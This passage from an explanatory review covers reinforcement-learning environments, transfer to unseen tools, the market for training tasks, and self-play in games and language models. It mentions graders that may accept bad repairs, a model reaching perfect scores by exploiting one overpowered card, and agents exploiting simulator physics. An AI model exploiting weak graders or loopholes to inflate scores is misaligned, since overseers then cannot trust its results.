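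The check shows that the tests accept a correct repair, but they may also accept a bad one. The calendar tests that left out the year 2100, for example, would have passed the check.

Most other kinds of work have no archive like GitHub, so DeepSeek had an agent write environments for them. Given a category such as travel planning, the agent collected data from the internet, stored it in a database and wrote functions for looking things up in it. It then wrote a simple task, a program to solve it and another program to check the answer. The solving program could use only the lookup functions and ordinary logic, so the task was solvable with the tools the trained model would have. Once the answer passed the check, the agent made the task harder, adding new tools if necessary.

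One of the resulting tasks is to plan a three-day trip starting in Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan in total and have at least four stars each, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The conditions are looser for cheaper hotels. Finding a plan that meets all these conditions takes a long search, but a short program can check one almost instantly.

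DeepSeek kept only the synthetic tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. That left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments, about 5% of the roughly 85,000 tasks in its agent training. The other training tasks involved coding, web search and data analysis, mostly with real tools. The synthetic tasks were hard for the models of the time. On a sample of 50, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded on 12% of first attempts and GPT-5 on 62%.

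### Transfer to unseen tools

To test whether training on the synthetic tasks improved performance on other tasks, DeepSeek took a version of V3.2 that had not yet had reinforcement learning and trained it on those tasks alone. It turned off the model's extended reasoning so that longer thinking couldn't account for the gains. It then tested the model on three benchmarks whose environments and tools were not used in the reinforcement learning. τ²-bench simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. In MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, the model works with services such as databases, file systems and code repositories.

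Scores rose substantially on all three benchmarks, which is good evidence of transfer because the model had not practised with the tools they involved. DeepSeek found no such improvement in V3.2-Exp, a related model whose reinforcement learning had covered only search and coding. This suggests that the gain depended on the kind of practice, since reinforcement learning on those two tasks evidently wasn't enough.

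The same comparison gives less support to the hope that practice at hard tasks of any kind will improve performance on everything else. Coding and web search both require planning and tool use, yet training on them did not help a model handle an airline's customers. The synthetic tasks were much more like the benchmarks, since in both the model calls functions, reads the results and has to satisfy a list of conditions. DeepSeek doesn't report giving the two models equal amounts of training, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret.

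### Adding more environments

The 2026 position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* separates three ways to enlarge this kind of training: collecting more attempts, adding tasks within one world, and adding worlds with different rules. A hundred more requests involving the same hotel database would be new tasks, while a payroll system with its own tools and error messages would be a new environment. The paper argues that agents need new environments to cope with changes in rules, interfaces and feedback. By that standard, XLand's games were mostly new tasks in one environment.

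*Agent World Model* (2026) tested the effect of variety by training a model on different numbers of synthetic environments built from code and databases. Training on ten environments made the model much worse than before, training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further. Too little training would have left the model roughly where it started, so with ten environments it probably adapted to their peculiarities.

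Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) scaled up to 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools in *Agent-World*. They took themes from real online services and product documents, and had agents gather matching data from the web. In one of their methods for creating tasks, a program first picks a plausible chain of tool calls, such as finding an order and then checking its delivery date, and runs it to get the answer. A language model then writes a request that requires those steps, without naming the tools.

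Dong and colleagues trained small Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. As they increased the number of environments from zero to 1,978, the average score on four kinds of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Most of the improvement had come by the time they reached 500 environments, but scores were still rising at 1,978.

The 20-point gain overstates the effect of variety. The starting score of 18.4% matches the average of the untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same four tests. But the Agent-World models had imitated 40,000 examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning, so the full gain seems to include the benefits of that imitation and of having any reinforcement learning at all. About half the gain came from one test, web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. The gains beyond ten environments are a better guide to the effect of variety, but Dong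 and colleagues don't report holding the amount of training fixed. A cleaner experiment would give every model the same number of attempts and vary only the number of environments, as *Only-IF* did with instructions.

Skills transferred somewhat further than in DeepSeek's test. The 8-billion-parameter Agent-World model also improved at software repair and web research, and got no worse at mathematics. A model trained with EnvScaler, an earlier collection of synthetic environments, did worse on some coding tests than the Qwen model it started from. So the choice of environments matters as well as the number.

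Neither collection turned a small model into a strong one. On MCP-Mark, the 14-billion-parameter Agent-World model scored 13.3%, while GPT-5.2 scored 53.1%. This is consistent with the chess experiments, in which the base model was important.

Dong and colleagues also used their environments to find a model's weaknesses. They tested the model on new tasks, had another agent diagnose its failures from records of them, generated tasks aimed at those weaknesses, and trained the model again. After two rounds, the larger model's score on MCP-Mark's database tasks had risen from 29.5% to 38.1%, though some of the gain may simply come from the extra training. XLand's task filter served a similar purpose, but it measured only difficulty, whereas this agent can identify what went wrong.

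*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a much larger Chinese model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its developers say that reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks produced "compositional generalization", the ability to combine skills learned separately. This ability would let a few thousand environments prepare a model for far more kinds of work. But Kimi K3 also had a new network design and better pretraining, which together made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for its predecessor, so we can't tell from its high scores how much the variety of its environments contributed.

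### Buying and selling practice

Environments that machines write are cheap, but many of the ones companies train on still need people. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Specialist startups sell them, as do older data companies such as Surge and Mercor, which can quickly find experts to write tasks. AI companies also build their own, partly to keep their training priorities secret. Barber and Denain collected typical prices:

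| Item | Typical price or cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | Up to about $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, occasionally $20,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | About $2,400 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price |

At $200 to $2,000 each, DeepSeek's 4,417 synthetic tasks would have cost between $0.9 million and $8.8 million. The estimate for computing power comes from Mechanize, a startup that builds environments. If it is right, training on a broken task wastes more money than the company saved on the task's purchase price. Environments are still a small expense compared with total spending on computing power. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026.

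The hardest part of the business is making many tasks without lowering their quality. According to one founder, managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them. Buyers worry that contractors will have language models write the tasks, or that a hastily generated copy of a website will be too buggy to be useful for training.

As in R1's training, tasks also have to suit the model's current ability. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%. One suggested keeping some tasks that the model can't yet solve, because they may become useful later, and dropping tasks once the model passes them about 70% of the time. A good collection of tasks therefore goes out of date as the model improves.

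The first environments covered mathematics and coding, and the number covering office software is now growing quickly. SemiAnalysis reports that developers can combine environments that imitate Slack, Gmail and Salesforce. A simulated colleague might ask for a new feature over Slack while the model is halfway through writing a program. This is closer to a real job than separate puzzles are.

One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies focus heavily on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Filing an expense report is both, so companies will pay for thousands of such tasks. Judging whether a colleague is ready for promotion may be more valuable, but nobody can write a reliable grader for it. The choice of tasks hardly matters if skills transfer widely, but otherwise a model's abilities will depend on which tasks companies buy.

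### Will better environments cause a jump?

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people already know. They also argued that developers are running short of human data good enough to improve the strongest models. They proposed that agents learn mostly from the results of their own actions, over months or years, with rewards taken from the world. A health assistant, for example, might learn from a user's sleep and resting heart rate instead of from someone's opinion of its advice.

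Today's environments put only part of this idea into practice. The model learns from what its actions cause, but people or other models choose the tasks, and each attempt normally ends when the task does. Silver and Sutton imagined a continuous stream of experience, which an agent would lack if it stopped learning when its developers released it.

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), compared the reinforcement learning of the time with language models before GPT-3. They predicted that training across thousands of varied environments would produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

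They based their estimate of how much practice this would take on DeepSeek-R1. They assumed it trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems that would each take a person five minutes, or about six years of continuous work in total. They estimated that R1's reinforcement learning used 6 × 10^23 operations. They wanted about a thousand times as many, to match the pretraining of a leading model, which means 6,000 years of human work if the practice grows in proportion. They rounded this to 10,000 years, roughly the labour that went into a project like Windows Server 2008, and warned that the number could change if developers repeat tasks more or less often.

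GPT-3's variety came from text that people had already written, but nobody has 10,000 years' worth of environments ready to use. Barnett and colleagues proposed making them from existing software, a method they call replication training. The model receives a detailed specification of a program, such as an encryption tool, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. The grader runs both programs and compares their behavior, penalizing small errors that a quick reader would miss. A large task can amount to months of human work. Barnett and colleagues acknowledged that programmers rarely have to copy a program exactly, and doubted that this training alone would produce good managers or planners outside software.

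*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, responded to a related claim, that companies had so far trained on poor environments and would see a sudden leap once they got good ones. Redwood Research expected better environments to matter a great deal but not to push progress above its existing trend. It reasoned that the trend already consisted of advances like this one. Companies had been improving their environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, and without new advances of similar size, progress would have fallen below the trend.

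One counterargument is that AI systems might soon build good environments for themselves, which would speed up their own training. In a post, Redwood Research predicted that models would first help people make mediocre environments, then gradually do more of the work, with no particular threshold at which progress would suddenly accelerate. It guessed that models might be about three years away from building high-quality environments mostly without help. DeepSeek's agent was writing environments within three months of that post, which makes the guess look too long. But those environments were fairly simple databases with lookup functions, well short of a convincing copy of a workplace, so they are also consistent with gradual progress.

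Benchmark results so far favour Redwood Research's view that there would be no jump. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about the same rate from late 2024 to June 2026, while companies were buying environments in large numbers. The environments may still have contributed substantially, since progress might have slowed without them, as Redwood Research's argument implies.

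GPT-6 Astra, released after that period, comes closer to what Barnett and colleagues described, because it can quickly master unfamiliar games. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of combined research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the training environments.

### Uneven skills

Pachocki has remarked that AI improves faster at skills that are easy to measure. Reinforcement learning with automatic graders should have this effect. Mathematics and cybersecurity both offer many checkable tasks. Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

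In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked three researchers what technical obstacle could leave the world without superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of Zyphra, described models that excel at everything people put into a training environment but fall short on real tasks. He considered this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, pointed to bottlenecks. He said a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times as productive if its judgment is poor or it can't check its own work. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten thought the outcome depended on how far the current approach, transformers plus reinforcement learning, is from the best learner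 that could run on a chip.

ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the bleakest version of Millidge's scenario. Astra used on average about 52% fewer moves per level than the human baseline, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people even after they could finish the games. Astra used its own compact notation to record where objects were and which actions changed them. When ARC Prize let it run code in a separate test, it wrote a route planner for a maze game and later added programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols. A model that had only memorised solutions to its training environments couldn't have done this. However, each game gives clear feedback quickly, which much real work doesn't.

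Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested learning over many hours with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card game in which the player explores a wilderness. Models played the same opening section 10 or 30 times. They had the rules and a list of all the cards, and could keep notes between games. They knew that only the last fifth of the games would count, so they had plenty of room to experiment in the earlier ones. The game also requires little spatial reasoning, so poor vision is less likely to hold a model back.

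In July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve across 30 games. All three stayed far below an expert's score of about 20 out of 21. Mistakes remove cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to mistakes and gets around 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds, while random play gets about five. The models also tried few of the possible decks, although some decks can score twice as much as others and the models had plenty of games in which to test more.

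An experienced player's strategy guide helped the models complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though Epoch AI later found a larger effect with a more detailed guide. Epoch AI concluded that the models were still quite limited by what they had trained on, but thought that focused training on such games would probably help. Newer models started with higher scores than models from a year earlier, but they didn't improve from one game to the next. AdA's training rewarded that kind of learning, and a new employee needs it too.

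That result lasted about two months. Epoch AI now reports that the best models, beginning with Astra, play above the median human's level on average and occasionally match top players. According to Epoch AI's October 2026 *EBR-bench update*, Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. Finding the card was good play, since the rules allowed it, but it was learning from practice only if Astra found it by trying it out rather than by reading the card list before its first game. A high average score doesn't show whether a model learned from practice either. Comparing Astra's early and late games with the card removed would test this.

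## Self-play in Dota 2, StarCraft II and hide-and-seek

Multiagent training might spare developers from constantly buying or building new tasks, since opponents that keep learning would supply them. OpenAI and DeepMind tried it at large scale in 2018 and 2019. OpenAI's agents beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and DeepMind's ranked above 99.8% of players at StarCraft II. In simulated hide-and-seek, OpenAI's agents found strategies that the researchers had not expected. But the hide-and-seek training helped only slightly when OpenAI tested the agents on other tasks.

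### Why a lone learner runs out of problems

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, imagine someone alone at a Go board, placing black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and once the player has found it there is nothing left to learn. If a second player adds white stones, the task becomes a game that has occupied people for thousands of years.

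Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind thought that much AI research had the same limitation as the lone player. Researchers were training agents in rich 3D simulators, but an agent could become only as clever as its tasks required, and making new tasks was slow work, much like designing video games. Leibo and colleagues called this the "problem problem" and hoped that learners could instead set problems for one another. DeepMind later tackled it in XLand by using a program to generate games.

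They called the result an autocurriculum. In an ordinary curriculum, a researcher arranges tasks from easy to hard, but here each learner faces new challenges because the others keep adapting. Suppose a chess player wins every game with the same early attack. Once the opponent learns to defend against it, the player has to look for something else. The player doesn't need a special reward for trying new things, because the old attack no longer wins.

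Cooperation can create new problems too. If several villages fish in one lake, each gains by catching more, but the fish disappear if they all do. No village can prevent this by holding back alone. They could agree to punish overfishing, but each would prefer to leave the enforcement to the others. If they hire guards, somebody has to make sure the guards are honest. Leibo and colleagues suspected that solving one problem of this kind usually creates another at a higher level. The evidence from AI was limited to results such as a simulation in which some agents learned to punish others who took too much of a shared resource.

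### Climbing and cycling

Adaptation doesn't guarantee progress. Suppose an agent always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, and a developer trains each new version to beat the previous one. The next version always plays paper, the one after that scissors, and the one after that rock again. Every version beats its predecessor, but after three rounds of training the agent is back where it started.

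According to Leibo and colleagues, an autocurriculum is more likely to keep producing better strategies in a game like chess or Go, which has an enormous number of them. In a small game, the players either cycle through the same strategies or settle into an equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy. The learners also have to remember how to beat old strategies, or those strategies will work again. Developers therefore usually have an agent practise against many earlier versions of itself as well as the latest one.

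Some forgetting is harmless. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by self-play, often played certain openings partway through training and later dropped them, presumably because it had found better ones.

The simplest way to use old versions of the agent is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against an equal mixture of all of them. If the mixture contains one version that plays rock, one that plays paper and one that plays scissors, no single move beats it on average, so the agent has no reason to keep switching. In a long training run, however, the agent wastes many games on old versions that it beats nearly every time.

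### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy an opponent whose actions are mostly hidden. Many of its strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. To deal with this, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained DeepMind's AlphaStar in a league of agents with different purposes (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019).

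DeepMind wanted the main agents to be strong against every opponent. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents. Another 50% were against past members of the league, and they faced the hardest of these most often. The other 15% were against past players they had forgotten how to beat and past agents designed to exploit them.

If an agent beats opponent B with probability w_B, its chance of facing B in the games against past members is:

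P(B) = (1 − w_B)^p / Σ (1 − w_C)^p

The sum covers every possible opponent C, and the number p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult ones. With p = 2, an agent that wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against three opponents meets them about 1%, 28% and 71% of the time. It never meets an opponent it always beats.

DeepMind also trained "main exploiters" to find weaknesses in the main agents, and "league exploiters" to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. Because an exploiter only had to expose a weakness, it could rely on a trick that a well-prepared opponent would easily stop. DeepMind regularly reset exploiters to an earlier state so that they would look for new tricks.

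Vinyals and colleagues tested the design in a simplified setting with one map and one matchup. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824, a gap that corresponds to winning about 76% of games by their rating formula. They also compared plain self-play with a mixture that included past opponents. The ratings were nearly the same, at 1,519 and 1,540, but the plain self-play agent forgot more about how to beat its earlier versions. Its win rate against the most troublesome of them averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent.

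In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A at least 70% of the time. Nearly all involved an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, as expected when an autocurriculum produces stronger agents over time.

### The scale of AlphaStar and its debt to human players

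AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, and this alone put it above 84% of ranked players. DeepMind then trained 12 agents in the league for 44 days, running 16,000 games at once for each. The league eventually contained almost 900 saved versions of these agents.

DeepMind tested the final AlphaStar agents anonymously on StarCraft II's official online service, with limits on how fast they could act and how much of the map they could see at once. The agents won 61 of 90 games against opponents chosen by the service's matchmaking system, and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three of the game's races. Each race had its own main agent, so no single network had to master all three. Because the games were anonymous, they couldn't test whether people would find a reliable way to beat AlphaStar after playing it repeatedly.

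The human recordings mattered more than the league did. In the simplified tests, an agent trained without any human data was rated 149, compared with 418 for the easiest program built into the game and 936 for an agent that only imitated people. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that is good with ground troops gets worse when it first tries aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. To learn that aircraft are worth building, it would have to take thousands of suitable actions in a row by chance. A longer run without human data might have done better, but competition alone evidently didn't let the agent improve steadily at StarCraft.

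### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, and each team tries to destroy the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, in which the program OpenAI Five made around 20,000 decisions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained it without records of human games (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). It played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions, choosing a particular older version less often once it could beat it.

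OpenAI's team still helped the agent in other ways. It wrote a reward that gave credit for things like collecting resources as well as for winning, and fixed rules for buying items. It also had to help the agent explore. A powerful monster called Roshan killed the early agents so reliably that they learned to avoid it, and they kept avoiding it even after they were strong enough to beat it. OpenAI therefore randomized Roshan's health in each training game, so that weak agents sometimes beat it and learned that it was worth fighting.

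OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, with a network of about 159 million parameters. Adjusting the weights took about 6.7 × 10^22 operations, around a fifth of the number later used to train GPT-3. Running the practice games took roughly twice as many operations as adjusting the weights. OpenAI had expected Dota 2 to require new kinds of algorithm, but found that it mainly needed scale.

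In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, Dota 2's annual championship. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days to see whether anyone could find a weakness. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure counts as wins the 3,140 games its opponents abandoned; without them, it won 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it, 42 times in total.

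These games used only 17 of the 117 heroes, because OpenAI Five couldn't play the rest. Berner and colleagues found that training on 80 heroes instead of 17 slowed early progress by only about 20%, so a broader agent might not have needed much more training. However, they measured progress in games with just five of the heroes, so the result shows that variety did little harm to the agent's skill with those five but doesn't show how well it would have played the other 75.

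### New rules and new maps

Dota 2's developer regularly changes the game's rules, items and heroes, and OpenAI kept adding to what its agent could see and do. Retraining from scratch after each change would have been far too expensive, so Berner and colleagues instead modified the trained network using a method they called surgery. To enlarge part of the network, for example, they could add new units and set their outgoing connections to zero. The larger network initially behaved exactly like the old one, then gradually learned to use the new units as training continued. They performed surgery more than 20 times, about once every two weeks.

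This worked well enough for OpenAI to move to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against OG. That is some evidence that the agent was adaptable, since eight days is short compared with ten months. But engineers first altered its inputs and network by hand, and the agent then adapted through further training on a huge number of games, whereas a professional player can start adapting by reading a list of the changes.

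After the match, OpenAI trained a new agent from scratch on the final version of the game. Within two months, using about a fifth of the computing power, the new agent was winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The original agent's long history of surgery had apparently left it stuck at a lower level.

AlphaStar faced a smaller change when StarCraft's maker replaced some of the maps a few weeks before the online tests. Vinyals and colleagues did not retrain it, and had it play only on the four maps, out of seven, that were in both the old and new sets. Human players could restrict their maps in the same way, so this wasn't unfair, but the published results don't show how well AlphaStar would have played on an unfamiliar map.

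### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

Dota 2 and StarCraft have many rules that people wrote to make the games interesting. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) used a much simpler world for hide-and-seek, which makes it easier to see what competition added.

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with randomly placed walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. The agents are round and can move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees other players and objects only if they are in front of it and nothing blocks the view. A round has 240 time steps, and the seekers can't move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

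After that, each hider gets +1 at every step if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Agents also lose 10 points for going too far outside the arena. They get nothing for touching a box or a ramp, so they learn to use one only if it helps them hide or seek.

At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders learned to push boxes together or against walls, lock them, and shelter inside. The seekers took another 75 million rounds to learn to bring a ramp to the shelter and jump in. After about 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building their shelter.

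After 380 million rounds in total, the seekers had learned to drag a box to one of the locked ramps, climb onto the box, and ride it to the shelter. Baker and colleagues had not expected another strategy, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. This "box surfing" worked because an agent could push itself along even when it wasn't standing on the ground, and a box it was holding moved with it. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

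The agents also learned to work together. Several hiders often fetched separate boxes for one shelter, and when they had to lock all the boxes, a team of three locked 36% more than a single hider. In a variant where the hiders had to protect food, the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. The hiders instead pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in.

The hide-and-seek agents learned all this with a network of only 1.6 million parameters, but they needed 34 hours and 31.7 billion frames of play to reach the stage of moving the ramps away. Training failed altogether when Baker and colleagues used much less data for each update.

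Competition also had to be combined with variety to produce all six strategies. Without walls in the arena, the agents reached only four, and when each team also had just one member, they reached two. The autocurriculum therefore depended partly on practice in many different situations, which is the main ingredient of multitask training.

### Comparison with curiosity

Agents could also discover tools by themselves if they got a reward for reaching new situations. Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek with this kind of curiosity-driven training. In their simplest version, an agent that had been in a situation N times received a reward of:

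0.1 / √N

The first visit is worth 0.1 and the hundredth only 0.01, so the agent keeps looking for something new.

Rewarding the agent for finding new situations got it to move boxes when the researchers defined a situation only by where the boxes were, because moving them was then the only way to earn a reward. When the definition included everything the agent could observe, it moved the boxes much less, probably because it could find new situations by moving around. A more sophisticated curiosity method did only slightly better. Baker and colleagues concluded that curiosity needs someone to specify which changes are interesting, whereas competition automatically rewards useful changes.

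That is a real advantage for competition, though the comparison relied on how far agents and boxes moved, which is a crude measure of useful behaviour. The hide-and-seek designers also guided the agents somewhat by filling the arena with objects that could block a line of sight.

### The five transfer tests

Baker and colleagues then tested whether agents that had learned to build shelters and use ramps would learn five other tasks faster than agents pretrained by curiosity or agents that started from random weights. The tasks used the same kinds of objects, senses and movements as hide-and-seek, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer.

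| Test | What the agent had to do | Result of pretraining on hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls to the left or right, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Lock and return | Find a box in an arena with six rooms, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Discover the right order for locking four boxes, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both |
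| Construction from a blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as random weights, but slightly slower to learn |

In the object counting test, Baker and colleagues kept the agent's weights fixed and trained only a small added component to read the answer from its memory. Agents from the earliest stage of hide-and-seek, when they only ran and chased, did extremely well, but the ability disappeared later in training. Perhaps tracking moving objects mattered less once the hiders could lock themselves in, but the researchers didn't establish the reason.

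Lock and return gives the strongest evidence of transfer from hide-and-seek. Scores rose with each new strategy the agents had learned, and agents from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first. Remembering where things are was evidently useful in both tasks. Sequential lock also depends on memory and navigation, and performance on it generally improved as the agents progressed in hide-and-seek.

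The two building tests are more damaging. Hiders had spent hundreds of millions of rounds building shelters, yet this gave them no advantage in building one around a cylinder. They had a small advantage at following a blueprint, but agents taken from the first stage, before they had used any tools, did about as well as those from later stages, so the advantage probably didn't come from what they had learned about building.

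Baker and colleagues suspected that the agents' skills depended on the details of hide-and-seek. An agent might have learned to grab a nearby box when the seekers are about to be released, without learning the separate skill of putting a box where it is needed. They thought pretraining helped when an agent could reuse how it perceived the world, and failed when it needed to reuse a whole skill.

XLand's agents benefited far more from their earlier training when they practised new games than the hide-and-seek agents did, even though both worlds consisted mostly of simple objects, walls and ramps. XLand's agents had played hundreds of thousands of different games instead of one, which may have forced them to learn skills in a more reusable form. This suggests that varied goals matter more for transfer than clever opponents do, but the two projects differed in too many other ways to prove it.

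Neither Berner and colleagues nor Vinyals and colleagues published tests of their agents on tasks outside Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Both groups argued that their methods would work in many other domains. That may be right, but a developer who used either method on a new game would still have to train a new agent for it. Sutskever's 2018 question of how to get agents trained inside a game to solve tasks outside it was still unanswered.

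### Are the worlds too poor?

The most natural defence of the multiagent route is that these worlds contained too little to learn. Sutskever had expected unlimited pressure to improve, but an agent can only discover what is possible in its world. Baker and colleagues accepted that agents would probably not find a seventh strategy in hide-and-seek unless the game was changed. They expected agents to learn more general skills in worlds where they need the same skill for many purposes.

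Some evidence suggests that training with more agents helps. In Neural MMO, OpenAI put up to 128 agents at a time on a map where they had to find food and water and could attack one another. Agents explored more of the map when there were more of them, and different populations spread out to avoid competing. When OpenAI put agents from different groups together, those trained in larger groups consistently did better. But this test again took place in the game they had trained on.

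Leibo and colleagues offered a deeper explanation for why interaction with other agents might not be enough. Plenty of animals compete and cooperate, so autocurricula should exist throughout nature, yet only humans have built up technology over thousands of years. They attributed this difference to cultural memory. People copy useful inventions from one another, and each generation can build on what earlier ones learned. This lets a larger population survive, which brings more competition and inventions and makes it less likely that a skill will vanish because one expert dies.

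Language might have developed through a similar loop. Early human groups may have punished their most violent members, sometimes by killing them, so that over many generations people became more tolerant of strangers. That would have given them more opportunity to communicate, and better communication would have made it easier to agree on whom to punish. On this account, research that copies only individual abilities such as attention and planning will miss much of what made people intelligent. In a 2023 article, *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Leibo and several co-authors argued that AI's bottleneck was shifting from absorbing data to producing new data, and that interacting agents could supply it.

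This argument fits AlphaStar, which depended on nearly a million recorded human games, a form of cultural memory, and did terribly without them. It fits hide-and-seek less well. All the agents in the main experiment used the same weights, so anything learned from one agent's experience was immediately available to the others, whereas human teaching is much slower and less reliable. But the agents had no record that a learner with a different goal could use, as an engineer can use a mathematics book written for astronomers.

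Ngo's objection to appeals to evolution also applies to this argument from human history. Even if culture was essential to human intelligence, it doesn't follow that putting agents in a rich social world will usually produce anything similar.

Odyssey, a startup that builds world models, argues that the training world should change as the agents improve. In *Our Path to Superintelligence*, Cameron (2026) compares training in a fixed game to raising a civilisation in a world where fire is the only possible source of energy. What its people could discover would be limited, however clever they became. Cameron wants many agents to share a world that a neural network generates, with partners to coordinate with and rivals to outwit.

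Odyssey has built some of the pieces. Its Agora-1 lets several people or AI agents act in the same generated world. In PROWL-1, an agent searches for situations that a world model simulates badly, and Odyssey uses those failures to improve the model. As the failures become harder to find, the agent has to improve too, so the agent and the world model form an autocurriculum. But an agent could become excellent at finding a simulator's mistakes without learning much else. Cameron is also arguing for Odyssey's own products, and gives no results on whether agents trained this way do better at anything outside Odyssey's worlds.

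The reply that the worlds were too poor is hard to refute, because people can repeat it after every failure. A useful experiment would train two sets of agents for equally long in the same rich world, one with partners and rivals that keep learning and the other with partners and rivals whose behaviour stays fixed, then test both on tasks from outside that world. Such tests are easier to run when self-play starts from a language model, because the agents already have language and much of recorded human culture.

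## Language models trained by playing against themselves

Researchers can test a language model on mathematics after training it on poker, which lets them measure transfer far outside the game. They can't do this with an agent trained only on hide-and-seek. Since 2025, several groups have tried self-play on language models, nearly always with 1 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

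In most experiments with self-play in language models, either two copies of a model play a game against each other, or one copy makes up problems and the other solves them. Scores on tests outside the training rose, in some cases by 10 points or more. It is much less clear that training against another copy caused the gains, because some of these models get better at mathematics even when the rewards in their training are meaningless.

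### Two copies play a game

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used three text games: tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game about trading resources, and Kuhn Poker, played with a three-card deck. All three are zero-sum. The winner gets +1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both players 0. One network plays both sides. The prompt specifies which player it is, and the network writes out its reasoning before each move.

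In a hand of Kuhn Poker, each player puts in one chip and receives a card. Suppose the first player has the king and bets a second chip, while the other has the jack, the lowest card. The model playing the jack calculates that calling would lose two chips and folding only one, so it folds. The first player gets +1 and the second gets −1. As in R1's training, the final result determines the reward for every step, so training on this hand makes the second player's correct fold less likely.

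The two roles also aren't equally easy, since moving first helps in tic-tac-toe. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average b of the results for each role in each game, and calculate the advantage A from the result R:

A = R − b

Suppose the first player at tic-tac-toe has recently averaged +0.4 and the second −0.4. Training subtracts each player's average, or baseline, from its result, so a win gives the first player an advantage of +0.6 but would give the second +1.4. A draw gives the first player −0.4 and the second +0.4, so it counts as a good result for the second player. Without separate baselines, the models gradually stopped reasoning, and their working shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

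Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight exams unrelated to the games, six of them in mathematics. After 400 training steps, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. The 8-billion-parameter version's average rose from 39.5% to 49.6%. Training the 4-billion-parameter model to imitate 25,000 games played by a 32-billion-parameter model raised its average only to 39.7%.

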